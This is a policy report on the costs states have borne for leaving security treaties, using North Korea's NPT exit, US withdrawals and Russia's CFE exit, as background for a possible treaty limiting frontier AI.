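# What States Have Paid for Leaving Security Treaties, and What Leaving an AI Agreement Might Cost

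## The five treaties, how states left them, and what counts as a cost

Most arms control treaties let a member leave after notifying the other members, usually with a reason, and waiting a few months. When a state leaves, critics at home and abroad commonly predict sanctions, an arms race or a loss of trust. Between 2002 and 2023, three states left five major security treaties. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies. Russia suspended and later left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE).

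Some researchers now propose treaties to limit the development of advanced AI, so the cost of those exits has become a practical question for AI governance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that such a treaty let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, much as the nuclear treaties do.

### What the treaties limited

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, treats the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 differently from its other members. The articles in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), commit those other members not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep a right to civilian nuclear technology and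 receive a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 kept the United States and the Soviet Union largely undefended against each other's long-range missiles. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the treaty allowed each country to defend one area with up to 100 launchers and interceptors, and banned both from developing, testing or deploying defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

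The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft.

The Open Skies Treaty, which does not limit weapons, lets members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory with three days' notice, up to a yearly quota and using sensors that meet an agreed standard (Anderson and Vaddi 2020, *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?*). Every member receives the photographs, including members with no aircraft or satellites of their own.

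NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the CFE Treaty in 1990 to cap heavy equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. The text on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) site allows each bloc 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No state could hold more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total (13,300 for tanks), and members had to exchange data and admit inspectors.

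### The right to leave

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The negotiators took this wording from the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Nielsen and Simpson 2004) and added further requirements. A state leaving the NPT must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state the events behind its decision.

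Only the departing state decides whether its reasons satisfy the formula. Evans (2021) bases this reading on the phrase "if it decides" and on the absence of any body with power to review the reasons, in *Going, Going, Gone?*, a study of whether Iran could lawfully leave the NPT. He finds only one limit, the general duty of good faith, which rules out a pretext. The United States similarly argued at an NPT meeting in 2007 that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal on the ground that the reasons are frivolous.

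Even a state that gives defective notice has probably still left the treaty. Evans follows two other lawyers, Asada and Kirgis, who read the three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving, so a state that breaks it may owe reparation but is no longer a party. If a state can make its exit lawful this easily, most of the consequences must come from how other governments choose to respond, because the treaty itself imposes very few.

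The remaining treaties have different procedures. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and only to the other parties. Article XIX of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) requires 150 days. It also allows a state to leave if another member builds up weapons outside the treaty's limits enough to threaten the balance of forces in Europe. A CFE notice triggers a conference of the members within 21 days. For Open Skies, Anderson and Vaddi describe a notice period of at least six months, with a conference 30 to 60 days after notice is given.

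The delay gives the other members time to persuade the departing state to stay or, if that fails, to prepare for its absence. It is fairly short by the standards of other treaties. Finke, using Koremenos and Nau's comparison of 86 agreements, puts a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile.

### Withdrawal, suspension and violation

A state that withdraws from a treaty follows the treaty's own procedure, and its obligations end with the notice period, whereas a state that violates a treaty breaks it while still bound. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) criticises theories of international relations in which states can only comply or defect, because a state that leaves openly faces different prospects of sanction and different damage to its reputation from one that cheats.

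Helfer notes, however, that a state remains answerable for violations from before its exit took effect. This matters for North Korea in particular because in October 2002, while the NPT still bound it, the United States announced that the North Koreans had confirmed a hidden nuclear weapons programme.

Suspension is harder to classify because the state stops carrying out the treaty but remains a party to it, and whether this is lawful depends on the grounds. Anderson and Vaddi describe the customary rule, reflected in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that a party specially affected by a material breach may suspend its own obligations towards the violator. A material breach is a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States relied on this rule in 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate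 Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty on the day it gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own the same day. As a result, neither country spent the six-month notice period under the treaty's limits.

Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty had a weaker legal basis. NTI (1990), a copy of the treaty from the Nuclear Threat Initiative with a later note on Russia's status, records that Russia announced the suspension on 14 July 2007, to take effect after 150 days, the treaty's notice period for withdrawal. The treaty's articles contain no procedure for suspension.

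Russia's central complaint was that NATO members had not ratified a 1999 adapted version of the treaty, which was not a breach. They had made ratification conditional on Russia removing its forces from Georgia and Moldova. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, tells this history but calls Russia's 2007 suspension a withdrawal. Russia remained a party until 2023, so for sixteen years other members could argue that it was violating a treaty it had not left.

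### How each state left

Six formal steps took the three states out of the five treaties.

| Treaty | Leaving state | Date of notice | Date of effect | Stated reason | Did the other parties accept the exit as lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | North Korea | 12 March 1993; put on hold 11 June 1993; revived 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003, by North Korea's count | American hostility and military exercises; bias in the IAEA | Unsettled. In 2003 the dispute concerned procedure more than reasons |
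| ABM | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles; end of the Soviet Union | Yes. No party challenged it |
| INF | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Russian violation, through the 9M729 missile | In effect. Russia denied the violation and questioned American motives, but the treaty lapsed on schedule |
| Open Skies | United States | May 2020 | November 2020 | Russian violations | Yes, under the treaty. The legal dispute concerned American domestic law |
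| CFE (suspension) | Russia | 14 July 2007 | December 2007 | NATO members' failure to ratify the adapted treaty | Doubtful. The treaty has no article on suspension |
| CFE (withdrawal) | Russia | June 2023 | November 2023 | NATO enlargement | Yes. Article XIX gives the right |

The ABM case shows that the quality of a state's reasons for leaving matters little. Evans reports two scholarly objections to the American notice. Penney argued that the end of the Soviet Union, by then a decade in the past, could not in good faith be called an extraordinary event, though she accepted that newer threats from terrorists and hostile states might be. Ahlström went further and doubted that the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction fell within the subject of the treaty. Evans rightly finds this second objection unconvincing, because a treaty about defences against long-range missiles is plainly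 concerned with who possesses such missiles. The argument stayed among lawyers, and neither Russia nor any other party contested the validity of the American reasons.

Governments disagreed about the facts and motives behind the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Russia denied that its missile broke the treaty and accused the United States of having long wanted to end it, while American allies endorsed the American account. China, which was never a party, accused the United States of seeking a military advantage. Evans concludes that none of these disputes affected the validity of the withdrawal.

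The doubt about the US withdrawal from Open Skies concerned domestic law. Congress had instructed the secretaries of defence and state to notify it 120 days before any notice of withdrawal, which in effect extended the treaty's six-month notice period to ten months. Anderson and Vaddi reported on 22 April 2020 that the administration had taken no formal step, so the 120 days could not have passed when it gave notice in May. They thought the courts were unlikely to intervene, partly because the statute did not expressly forbid withdrawal during that period. Even if the early notice broke the statute, it would not have breached the treaty.

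North Korea's exit is the only one whose legal effect remains in dispute. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) reports that North Korea revived that notice ten years later, claiming that it had to wait only the remaining day and did not have to notify the other members or the Security Council again. Article X does not provide for suspending a notice. A new notice given on 10 January 2003 would have taken effect on 10 April.

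In 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia had questioned whether North Korea's reasons qualified as extraordinary events under the treaty. Evans finds no comparable challenge to its reasons in 2003, and as late as 2011 the NPT's members had issued no statement on the withdrawal. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Evans draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Resolution 1874 of 2009, in which the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement and return to the treaty "at an early date", because a state can only return to something it has left. The wording supports either reading, since the demand for a retraction also suggests that the announcement had not settled the matter. This legal question matters less for measuring costs, because North Korea stopped taking part in 2003 and other governments had to deal with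 a state that did not regard itself as bound.

### What counts as a cost

An exit cost is what a state loses because it left, compared with what it would have lost had it stayed and otherwise acted the same. The second half of that definition describes a counterfactual, a course of events that did not happen, so nobody can read the cost directly from whatever followed the exit. It has to be estimated as a difference:

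exit cost = sanctions + counter-armament + lost information + released limits + lost reputation − gains from leaving

Each term covers only the part that the exit caused.

- Sanctions include trade and financial measures, and also the loss of aid or diplomatic contact.
- Counter-armament means weapons that another state builds or deploys because the exit removed a limit or created a threat. The cost to the departing state is the added danger, or the expense of meeting it.
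- Lost information is what the state no longer learns from inspections, data exchanges and overflights.
- Released limits are the freedom that the other side regains. A rival that may now build a weapon is harder to plan against, even if it never builds one. Once it does build, the weapon belongs under counter-armament, and counting it under both terms would inflate the total.
- Lost reputation is a fall in other states' belief that the departing state will keep its commitments, with whatever that does to later negotiations.
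- Gains from leaving include weapons the state may now lawfully build, money it no longer spends on compliance, and secrets that inspectors no longer see.

Sanctions are measured in money and lost information in flights or inspections, while reputation has no agreed measure, so these terms can be listed as gains and losses but not added into a single figure. The overall cost can also be negative, meaning the state was better off for leaving. Harm to its allies or to the rest of the world counts only to the extent that it comes back to affect the departing state.

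The words "otherwise acted the same" matter a lot when the state did something the treaty forbade. The right comparison is then with a state that did the same thing while still a member and was punished for the violation. The comparison should also hold constant the state's other conduct around the time of its exit, even if that conduct was unrelated to the treaty.

Suppose a country gives notice and leaves a treaty that caps its coastal missile batteries, and in the same month its troops seize an island from a neighbour. Its trading partners respond with sanctions that cost it $10 billion a year, but they would have imposed $9 billion of those sanctions for the island alone. The country would have lost that $9 billion even if it had stayed in the treaty, so only the remaining $1 billion a year counts as a cost of leaving.

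## Sanctions and isolation after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea when the country left the NPT in January 2003, although North Korea now looks like the clearest case of a state punished for leaving a treaty because its UN sanctions are exceptionally heavy. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, forty-five months after the exit and five days after North Korea announced a nuclear test. The worst economic damage came another decade later, when the Council responded to further tests and missile launches by banning most of the country's exports.

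### From the reactor freeze to the Security Council

In 1993, a month after the IAEA demanded a special inspection of its nuclear sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it soon suspended that notice. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and related plants at Nyongbyon. The United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and for heavy fuel oil until the reactors were ready.

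The arrangement came apart in late 2002, shortly after the American announcement about North Korea's hidden programme, which was for enriching uranium. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* gives the dates:

- 14 November 2002: the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the international body building the reactors, concludes that the enrichment programme violates both the Agreed Framework and the NPT. Its board suspends fuel oil deliveries from December.
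- 12 December: North Korea tells the IAEA that it is lifting the freeze because the oil has stopped.
- 22 December: North Korea starts cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras.
- 27 December: North Korea orders the inspectors to leave.
- 10 January 2003: North Korea revives its notice of withdrawal.
- 12 February: the IAEA's board declares North Korea in further non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and refers the matter to the Security Council.
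- 9 April: the Council discusses the situation and expresses "concern".

The Council's discussion produced no sanctions. It came one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect under the treaty's full three-month notice period. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Russia considered the referral premature, and American officials assured doubtful governments that it would not lead to a sanctions resolution, at least not in the immediate future. There were still no sanctions after American officials confirmed, two weeks after the referral, that North Korea had restarted the five-megawatt reactor frozen since 1994, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* records.

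Governments instead tried to bargain. In September 2005, more than two years after the withdrawal, six-party talks between the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States produced a joint statement in which North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. This shows that the other governments were willing to tolerate the withdrawal for years while they negotiated, but not that North Korea could leave without risk. The United States had ruled out sanctions only for the time being, and North Korea could not know how long that would last.

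### What the Council banned, and in response to what

In July 2006 the Council condemned North Korea for a series of missile launches and urged it to return to the talks. North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October, and on 14 October the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718.

The Security Council adopted this resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every UN member once it has found a threat to international peace. The Council based that finding on the tension caused by the claimed test, according to the full text in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2006). It also deplored North Korea's announcement of withdrawal from the NPT and demanded that North Korea retract it, but the withdrawal was not its legal ground for acting.

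The withdrawal did affect the terms for lifting sanctions. The Council committed to reviewing the sanctions in light of North Korea's compliance with the whole resolution, including the demand to return to the NPT. Formally, North Korea would not have met those terms if it had stopped testing but stayed outside the treaty. Individual governments asked for less. The British representative told the Council that his country would lift the measures if North Korea returned to the six-party talks.

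Five later resolutions account for most of the tightening that followed.

| Resolution | Year | Event the Council condemned | Main prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | 2006 | Nuclear test of 9 October 2006 | Trade in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods; sales of luxury goods to North Korea; asset freeze and travel ban for people linked to the weapons programmes |
| 1874 | 2009 | Nuclear test of 2009 | Wider arms embargo, covering arms-related training and services bought from North Korea |
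| 2270 | 2016 | Nuclear test of 6 January and rocket launch of 7 February 2016 | Exports of coal, iron and iron ore, with exemptions; exports of gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore and rare earths; sales of aviation fuel to North Korea; most banking links |
| 2371 | 2017 | Missile launches of 3 and 28 July 2017 | All exports of coal, iron, iron ore, lead, lead ore and seafood, apart from a narrow exception for foreign coal in transit; any increase in North Korean workers abroad |
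| 2375 | 2017 | Nuclear test of 2 September 2017 | Textile exports; sales of natural gas liquids to North Korea; refined oil above 2 million barrels a year; new work permits; joint ventures |
| 2397 | 2017 | Ballistic missile launch | Refined oil above 500,000 barrels a year |

Each of these resolutions followed a nuclear test or a launch. The International Peace Institute (2010) describes the sanctions of 2006 and 2009 as responses to the tests. The Council also sanctioned Iran over its nuclear programme while Iran was a member of the NPT, which is another reason to doubt that leaving the treaty led to the sanctions on North Korea.

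The first resolutions targeted the weapons programmes and the elite. Resolution 1718 did not restrict ordinary trade, and China voted for it but objected to inspections of North Korean cargo. Japan went further on its own, announcing two days after the nuclear test that it would close its ports to North Korean ships and ban all North Korean imports.

Ten years later the Council extended its sanctions to the wider economy. Resolution 2270, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016), required every state to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea and to close North Korean bank branches on its territory within ninety days. It also banned North Korean sales of coal and iron, but exempted those made "exclusively for livelihood purposes" and unconnected with the weapons programmes, a condition that buyers could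 interpret loosely.

The Council removed that exemption in August 2017. UN News' *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches* describes the change as a full ban on minerals that North Korea could previously sell in limited amounts. The United Nations' *Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)*, the oversight committee's summary of the measures, also includes lead, lead ore and seafood among the banned goods.

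In September 2017, the UN Security Council added textiles to its ban on North Korean exports. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017), Japan's representative estimated that the textile ban would cost North Korea $800 million, and the American representative said that 90 per cent of the country's exports were now fully banned. In Resolution 2397, the Council later condemned a ballistic missile launch and cut North Korea's allowance for refined oil to a quarter of the level set in September.

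### The measured damage

North Korea publishes no regular national accounts, so the usual figures come from South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea. Its *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2017* (2018) puts exports at $2.82 billion in 2016 and $1.77 billion in 2017. Its *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019) puts them at $0.24 billion in 2018, a fall of more than 90 per cent in recorded exports since 2016.

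| Year | Exports (US$ billion) | Estimated change in real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.82 | +3.9% |
| 2017 | 1.77 | −3.5% |
| 2018 | 0.24 | −4.1% |
| 2019 | 0.28 | +0.4% |
| 2021 | 0.08 | Negative |
| 2024 | 0.36 | +3.7% |
| 2025 | 0.47 | +3.5% |

The export figures for 2019 to 2024 come from South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Exports Hit Five-Year High Last Year at $360 Million* (2025).

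The timing helps to show which sanctions worked. Exports rose by 4.6 per cent in 2016 even though Resolution 2270 had banned coal and iron sales in March, probably because the resolution exempted sales for livelihood purposes. Exports fell once the Council tightened the rules. Mineral exports dropped by 56 per cent in 2017 and by a further 92 per cent in 2018, the first full year without the exemption. The textile ban stopped almost all recorded textile exports, which fell by 99.5 per cent in 2018. Mining output shrank by 11 per cent in 2017 and by almost 18 per cent in 2018.

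The same series shows no similar shock after the exit itself. The Bank of Korea estimates that the economy grew by 3.8 per cent in 2005, two years after North Korea left the treaty. Between 2011 and 2014, with the sanctions of 2006 and 2009 in force, it grew by about 1 per cent a year. That was slow growth rather than a collapse, and North Korea's economy had many problems besides sanctions.

These export figures exclude trade with South Korea. Goods trade between the two countries fell from $2.7 billion in 2015 to less than $1 million in 2017, after the Kaesong Industrial Complex, a joint factory park in the North, closed in 2016. North Korea probably lost much less than the full value of that trade, because South Korean firms sent materials to Kaesong for assembly and took the finished goods back. The loss of this trade was not part of the UN measures, but it was part of North Korea's isolation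 in the same period.

All of these numbers are uncertain. The Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* notes that North Korea has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s, and that the Bank of Korea relies on intelligence and on information from foreign trade agencies and South Korea's Ministry of Unification. Some specialists consider the bank's estimates too optimistic. The bank values North Korean output at South Korean prices and warns against comparing the results with other countries' figures.

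The trade figures also leave out some of North Korea's income. In 2018 it imported $2.6 billion of goods, more than ten times what it exported. It must have covered the gap with savings, credit or earnings that customs data do not show, such as smuggling or wages from workers abroad. The collapse in recorded exports therefore overstates the fall in foreign income by an amount nobody can measure.

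Sanctions were only one cause of the contraction. Drought hurt farming in 2018, and the economy shrank again from 2020 to 2022. In 2020, North Korea closed its borders against COVID-19 and exports fell to less than a third of their 2019 level. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Economy Grows for the First Time in 4 Years* (2024) attributes the recovery in 2023 partly to the easing of those controls. The sharp fall in exports during 2017 and 2018 can be attributed to sanctions with the most confidence, because the losses were concentrated in the goods the Council had banned.

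### The lost reactors and the fuel oil

By 2003 North Korea had little civilian nuclear cooperation left to lose. The IAEA's board had suspended all non-medical technical assistance in June 1994, and North Korea had quit the agency three days later. Only the bargain in the Agreed Framework remained.

KEDO stopped delivering fuel oil to North Korea before the country left the NPT, because of its enrichment programme. North Korea would have lost the oil even if it had stayed in the treaty while keeping the programme, so the loss is not an exit cost as this report defines the term.

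The two reactors were worth far more. They were to generate about 2,000 megawatts, four hundred times the capacity of the small reactor North Korea had frozen. According to the IAEA, construction had kept to schedule since February 2000. KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002 and expected to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005, but it never completed either reactor.

The reactor project was already heading for trouble before North Korea left the treaty, so its loss is hard to attribute mainly to leaving. The Agreed Framework required North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before KEDO delivered the reactors' key nuclear components. In September 2000, the IAEA calculated that verifying North Korea's original declaration of its nuclear material would take three to four years. To meet the delivery date, that work had to begin by mid-2002, and North Korea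 had not even agreed to discuss it. The discovery of the enrichment programme then gave KEDO's members a separate reason to stop. Leaving the treaty removed any remaining chance of rescuing the project, but that chance was probably small.

### Whether North Korea is still a party

The IAEA reports that the NPT's members, the treaty's three depositary governments (Russia, Britain and the United States) and the Security Council have issued no agreed statement on North Korea's withdrawal. Because the agency is not a party to the treaty, it cannot settle North Korea's status. This puts the agency in an awkward position, since its safeguards agreement with North Korea lasts only as long as the country remains a party to the treaty.

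Governments have sometimes disagreed about whether North Korea has left the NPT. At the meeting that adopted Resolution 1718, the British representative said that North Korea had contravened its commitments under the treaty, which suggests that Britain still considered it bound, while Argentina's representative said that it had withdrawn. UN News' *Security Council tightens sanctions on DPR Korea* (2013) records that the Council repeated its ambiguous demand that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal in March 2013.

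Governments have some reason to leave North Korea's status under the treaty unresolved. If they declared that it had left, they would accept that a state can prepare a weapons programme as a member and then leave, but if they declared it still a member, they would have to treat a nuclear-armed state as a party in permanent violation. The International Peace Institute listed North Korea's status among the issues of particular concern for the treaty's 2010 review conference, seven years after it announced its withdrawal.

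The dispute has mattered less in practice since October 2006, when the Security Council, in Resolution 1718, ordered North Korea to comply with "the obligations applicable to parties" under the NPT and with its safeguards agreement. Those duties now bind North Korea through the UN Charter, whether or not it is a party to the treaty. The Council also went beyond the NPT by demanding an end to ballistic missile launches and more access for inspectors than the safeguards agreement requires. Leaving the treaty therefore made North Korea legally free to build nuclear weapons for less than four years, if at all. North Korea ignored the new obligations, but it can no longer claim that withdrawal made its weapons lawful.

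Inspectors returned after a deal in the six-party talks in February 2007, and in July the IAEA confirmed that North Korea had shut down its plants at Nyongbyon. The inspectors left again in April 2009, when North Korea ended all cooperation.

### How the sanctions have weakened

Russia voted for Resolutions 1718, 2270, 2371 and 2375. In 2017 its representative told the Council that Russia did not accept North Korea's claim to be a nuclear-weapon state. Russia's war in Ukraine has since given it a use for North Korean weapons and soldiers.

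In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts, which the Security Council had set up under Resolution 1874 to monitor the sanctions. The panel had investigated evasion and helped the sanctions committee identify the firms and people responsible. The sanctions remain in force, because they have no expiry date and the Council would need a new resolution to lift them. But Russia, which can veto new measures, now buys goods from North Korea that the Council has banned.

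In June 2024 the leaders of North Korea and Russia signed a strategic partnership treaty. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026), North Korea then sent around 15,000 combat troops to support Russia. It has also increased its production of weapons for Russia, although the arms embargo forbids their sale.

The Bank of Korea credits Russia with much of North Korea's economic recovery. It estimates that the economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024, the fastest rate in eight years, as The Kathmandu Post's *North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024* (2025) reports. Growth in 2025 was almost as fast. According to Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year* (2026), the bank says that arms orders raised manufacturing output, Russian tourists brought business to hotels and transport, and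 North Korean workers sent abroad earned much more foreign currency. It says trade with China and a domestic factory-building programme also helped.

According to the bank's figures, published on 31 July 2026, real GDP was higher in 2025 than in 2017, when the Council imposed the harshest sanctions. That comparison starts from a low base, because output fell by 3.5 per cent in 2017. North Korea has not caught up with South Korea in relative terms, either. Its income per person was about 3.9 per cent of South Korea's in 2018 and 3.6 per cent in 2025, although revisions to the estimates make small differences unreliable.

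North Korea's old export trade has not recovered. Total recorded trade reached $3.13 billion in 2025, up 16 per cent from 2024, but exports were only $470 million, about a sixth of their 2016 value. The growth in exports came mainly from wigs, processed feathers and toys. Since the bank also reports rising arms production for Russia, the trade figures probably leave out much of what North Korea now sells. The bans on minerals and textiles still appear to hold down recorded exports, but North Korea has a new source of income from Russia's war.

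## Telling the cost of leaving from the cost of what the state did

North Korea tested nuclear weapons after leaving the NPT, and Russia left the CFE Treaty during its war in Ukraine. The losses they suffered after leaving therefore include punishment for the tests and the war. States also tend to leave treaties when their relations with the other members are already poor, and poor relations bring losses of their own.

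*Damaged Relations*, Schmidt's statistical study of treaty withdrawals, calls one version of this problem the byproduct argument. On this view, a shift in power or domestic politics causes both the exit and the loss of cooperation, and the exit itself has no effect. Other governments usually see an exit coming, because threats and failed negotiations precede it. If the byproduct argument is right, cooperation should start to fall before the state announces its exit.

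Schmidt has data on more than two hundred withdrawals. The five treaties here are too few for statistics to help much, but we can still compare states that left with states that did not, and states that did something punishable with states that did not.

### The two-by-two comparison

Punishable conduct here means an act that gave other governments grounds to punish a state whether or not it left a treaty, such as a nuclear test, an invasion or defiance of a Security Council order. The definition has to depend on those grounds, because defining the conduct by whether punishment followed would assume the comparison's conclusion.

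| | No new punishable conduct | New punishable conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Left a treaty** | United States, ABM Treaty, 2002: no sanctions. North Korea, NPT, January 2003 to October 2006: no UN sanctions until the nuclear test, apart from limits on missile trade after launches in July 2006. Russia, CFE Treaty, in the months after its suspension of December 2007: no comparable sanctions | North Korea from October 2006: UN sanctions after nuclear tests and missile launches. Russia from 2014: Western sanctions over Crimea, and much broader ones after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine |
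| **Did not leave** | India before May 1998, outside the NPT and observing a halt on tests: no sanctions under the American law on nuclear tests | India, May 1998: American and other sanctions after nuclear tests. Iran, December 2006: UN sanctions over uranium enrichment. Russia, December 2017: American export limits on two firms over a missile banned by the INF Treaty |

In the cases in the left-hand column, leaving a treaty had no visible effect on sanctions. The American case is weak evidence for this, because few countries were in a position to sanction the United States whatever it did. North Korea was much easier to punish. It doesn't fit the column perfectly, because it was already breaking its safeguards agreement when it left, and it restarted a reactor soon afterwards. But this strengthens the result, since even leaving while in breach brought no UN sanctions for more than three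 years.

The states in the right-hand column were sanctioned whether or not they had left a treaty. India had never joined the NPT, which it rejected as discriminatory. It tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, after a 24-year halt, and President Clinton imposed sanctions on 13 May. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) records that he also sanctioned Pakistan on 30 May, two days after its first tests.

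The American measures ended most aid, arms sales and government credit to India, and barred American banks from most lending to its government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, Japan also suspended aid loans reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, and Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark announced sanctions of varying severity. The Europeans and Japanese backed the United States in postponing World Bank loans.

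These sanctions weakened quickly. Congress exempted farm credit in July 1998, one day before the deadline for American growers to bid on a large Pakistani wheat order. President Clinton waived further measures that December, and President Bush waived the rest in September 2001, after the 11 September attacks. The Arms Control Association reports that India's finance minister told an interviewer the sanctions "had no meaning" for the economy, apart from some defence supplies. He had a motive to play them down, but the waivers suggest that the United States had lost interest in keeping them.

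The Security Council sanctioned Iran even though it had not left the NPT. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and in December, when Iran had not complied, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1737. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), banned trade in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of people and firms linked to the programmes. Iran's representative protested that the Council was punishing a member of the treaty, and said Iran was prepared to guarantee that it would never withdraw.

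### Whether leaving made the punishment heavier

The table gives good reason to doubt that leaving a treaty brings sanctions by itself. It doesn't rule out that a state that leaves and then tests a weapon suffers more than one that tests without leaving. North Korea has been under UN sanctions for twenty years, while the sanctions on India lasted a little over three and came mostly from individual governments. Part of that gap could be a penalty for leaving the NPT. But North Korea also tested repeatedly over more than a decade, and it had far less than India to offer other countries as a trading partner or ally.

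Iran is a better comparison for the first round of UN sanctions. The same fifteen Council members sanctioned North Korea in October 2006 and Iran ten weeks later, in December. North Korea had left the NPT and tested a weapon, and Iran had done neither. Both resolutions restricted nuclear and missile goods and froze assets. North Korea also faced bans on heavy weapons and luxury goods, and a travel ban on listed people. For Iran, the Council only asked governments to be vigilant about such travel.

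If the Council otherwise viewed the two countries alike, the exit added at most those additional measures to the first round. The nuclear test probably explains most of them. The later bans on North Korean exports are harder to compare this way because the country had carried out several more nuclear tests by then.

### What the legal text names

A government or council that imposes sanctions normally has to state its grounds, and the document often says what would end the sanctions. If neither the grounds nor the conditions for ending the sanctions mention the state's withdrawal from the treaty, the withdrawal probably did not cause the sanctions. Checking the legal text in this way gives a clear result in most of the cases.

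| Punishment | Ground in the legal text | Does the text mention an exit? |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on North Korea, October 2006 | Nuclear test | Yes. The Council deplored it and demanded a retraction |
| UN sanctions on Iran, December 2006 | Failure to suspend enrichment | No |
| American sanctions on India, May 1998 | Explosion of a nuclear device | No |
| American sanctions on Russia from 2014 | Violation of international law, over Ukraine | No |
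| American export limits on Russian firms, December 2017 | Production of a missile that the INF Treaty bans | No |

The law used against India is the clearest example. Section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, known as the Glenn Amendment, requires the president to impose sanctions if a "non-nuclear-weapon state" explodes a nuclear device. As the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* explains, the act uses the NPT's definition of that term, which depends on when a state first exploded a device. A state that tests therefore faces the same American penalty whether it belongs to the NPT, has left it or never joined.

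The sanctions on Russia also cite its conduct. In December 2016 *Russian Sanctions* (2016), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that controls sensitive exports, restricted sales to twenty-three more entities to support the existing sanctions on Russia "for violating international law". In the same month the European Union extended its own sanctions "regarding Ukraine" to the end of July 2017, according to the law firm White & Case. By then Russia had been out of the CFE Treaty in practice for nine years.

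American measures over the INF Treaty came closer to punishing treaty behaviour, but they punished a violation rather than a withdrawal. In December 2017 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2017) restricted exports to two Russian firms, Novator and Titan-Barrikady, for producing a ground-launched cruise missile and its launcher. Exporters needed a licence to sell the firms anything covered by American export rules, and the agency would normally refuse one. According to the rule, Russia and the United States were both still parties to the treaty. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Russian Companies Supporting New Cruise Missile Added to BIS Entity List* (2018) quotes the administration's aim of inducing Russia "to return to compliance".

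The practical effect was probably small, because two months earlier the U.S. Department of State's *CAATSA Section 231(d) Defense and Intelligence Sectors* (2017) had listed both firms as part of Russia's defence sector under a separate sanctions law.

When the United States moved to leave the INF Treaty, it was still the one imposing sanctions, and Russia, which it accused of cheating, was the target. Arbatov (2018), in *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty*, described the American decision to announce a withdrawal and new economic sanctions on Russia together as unprecedented in the history of disarmament.

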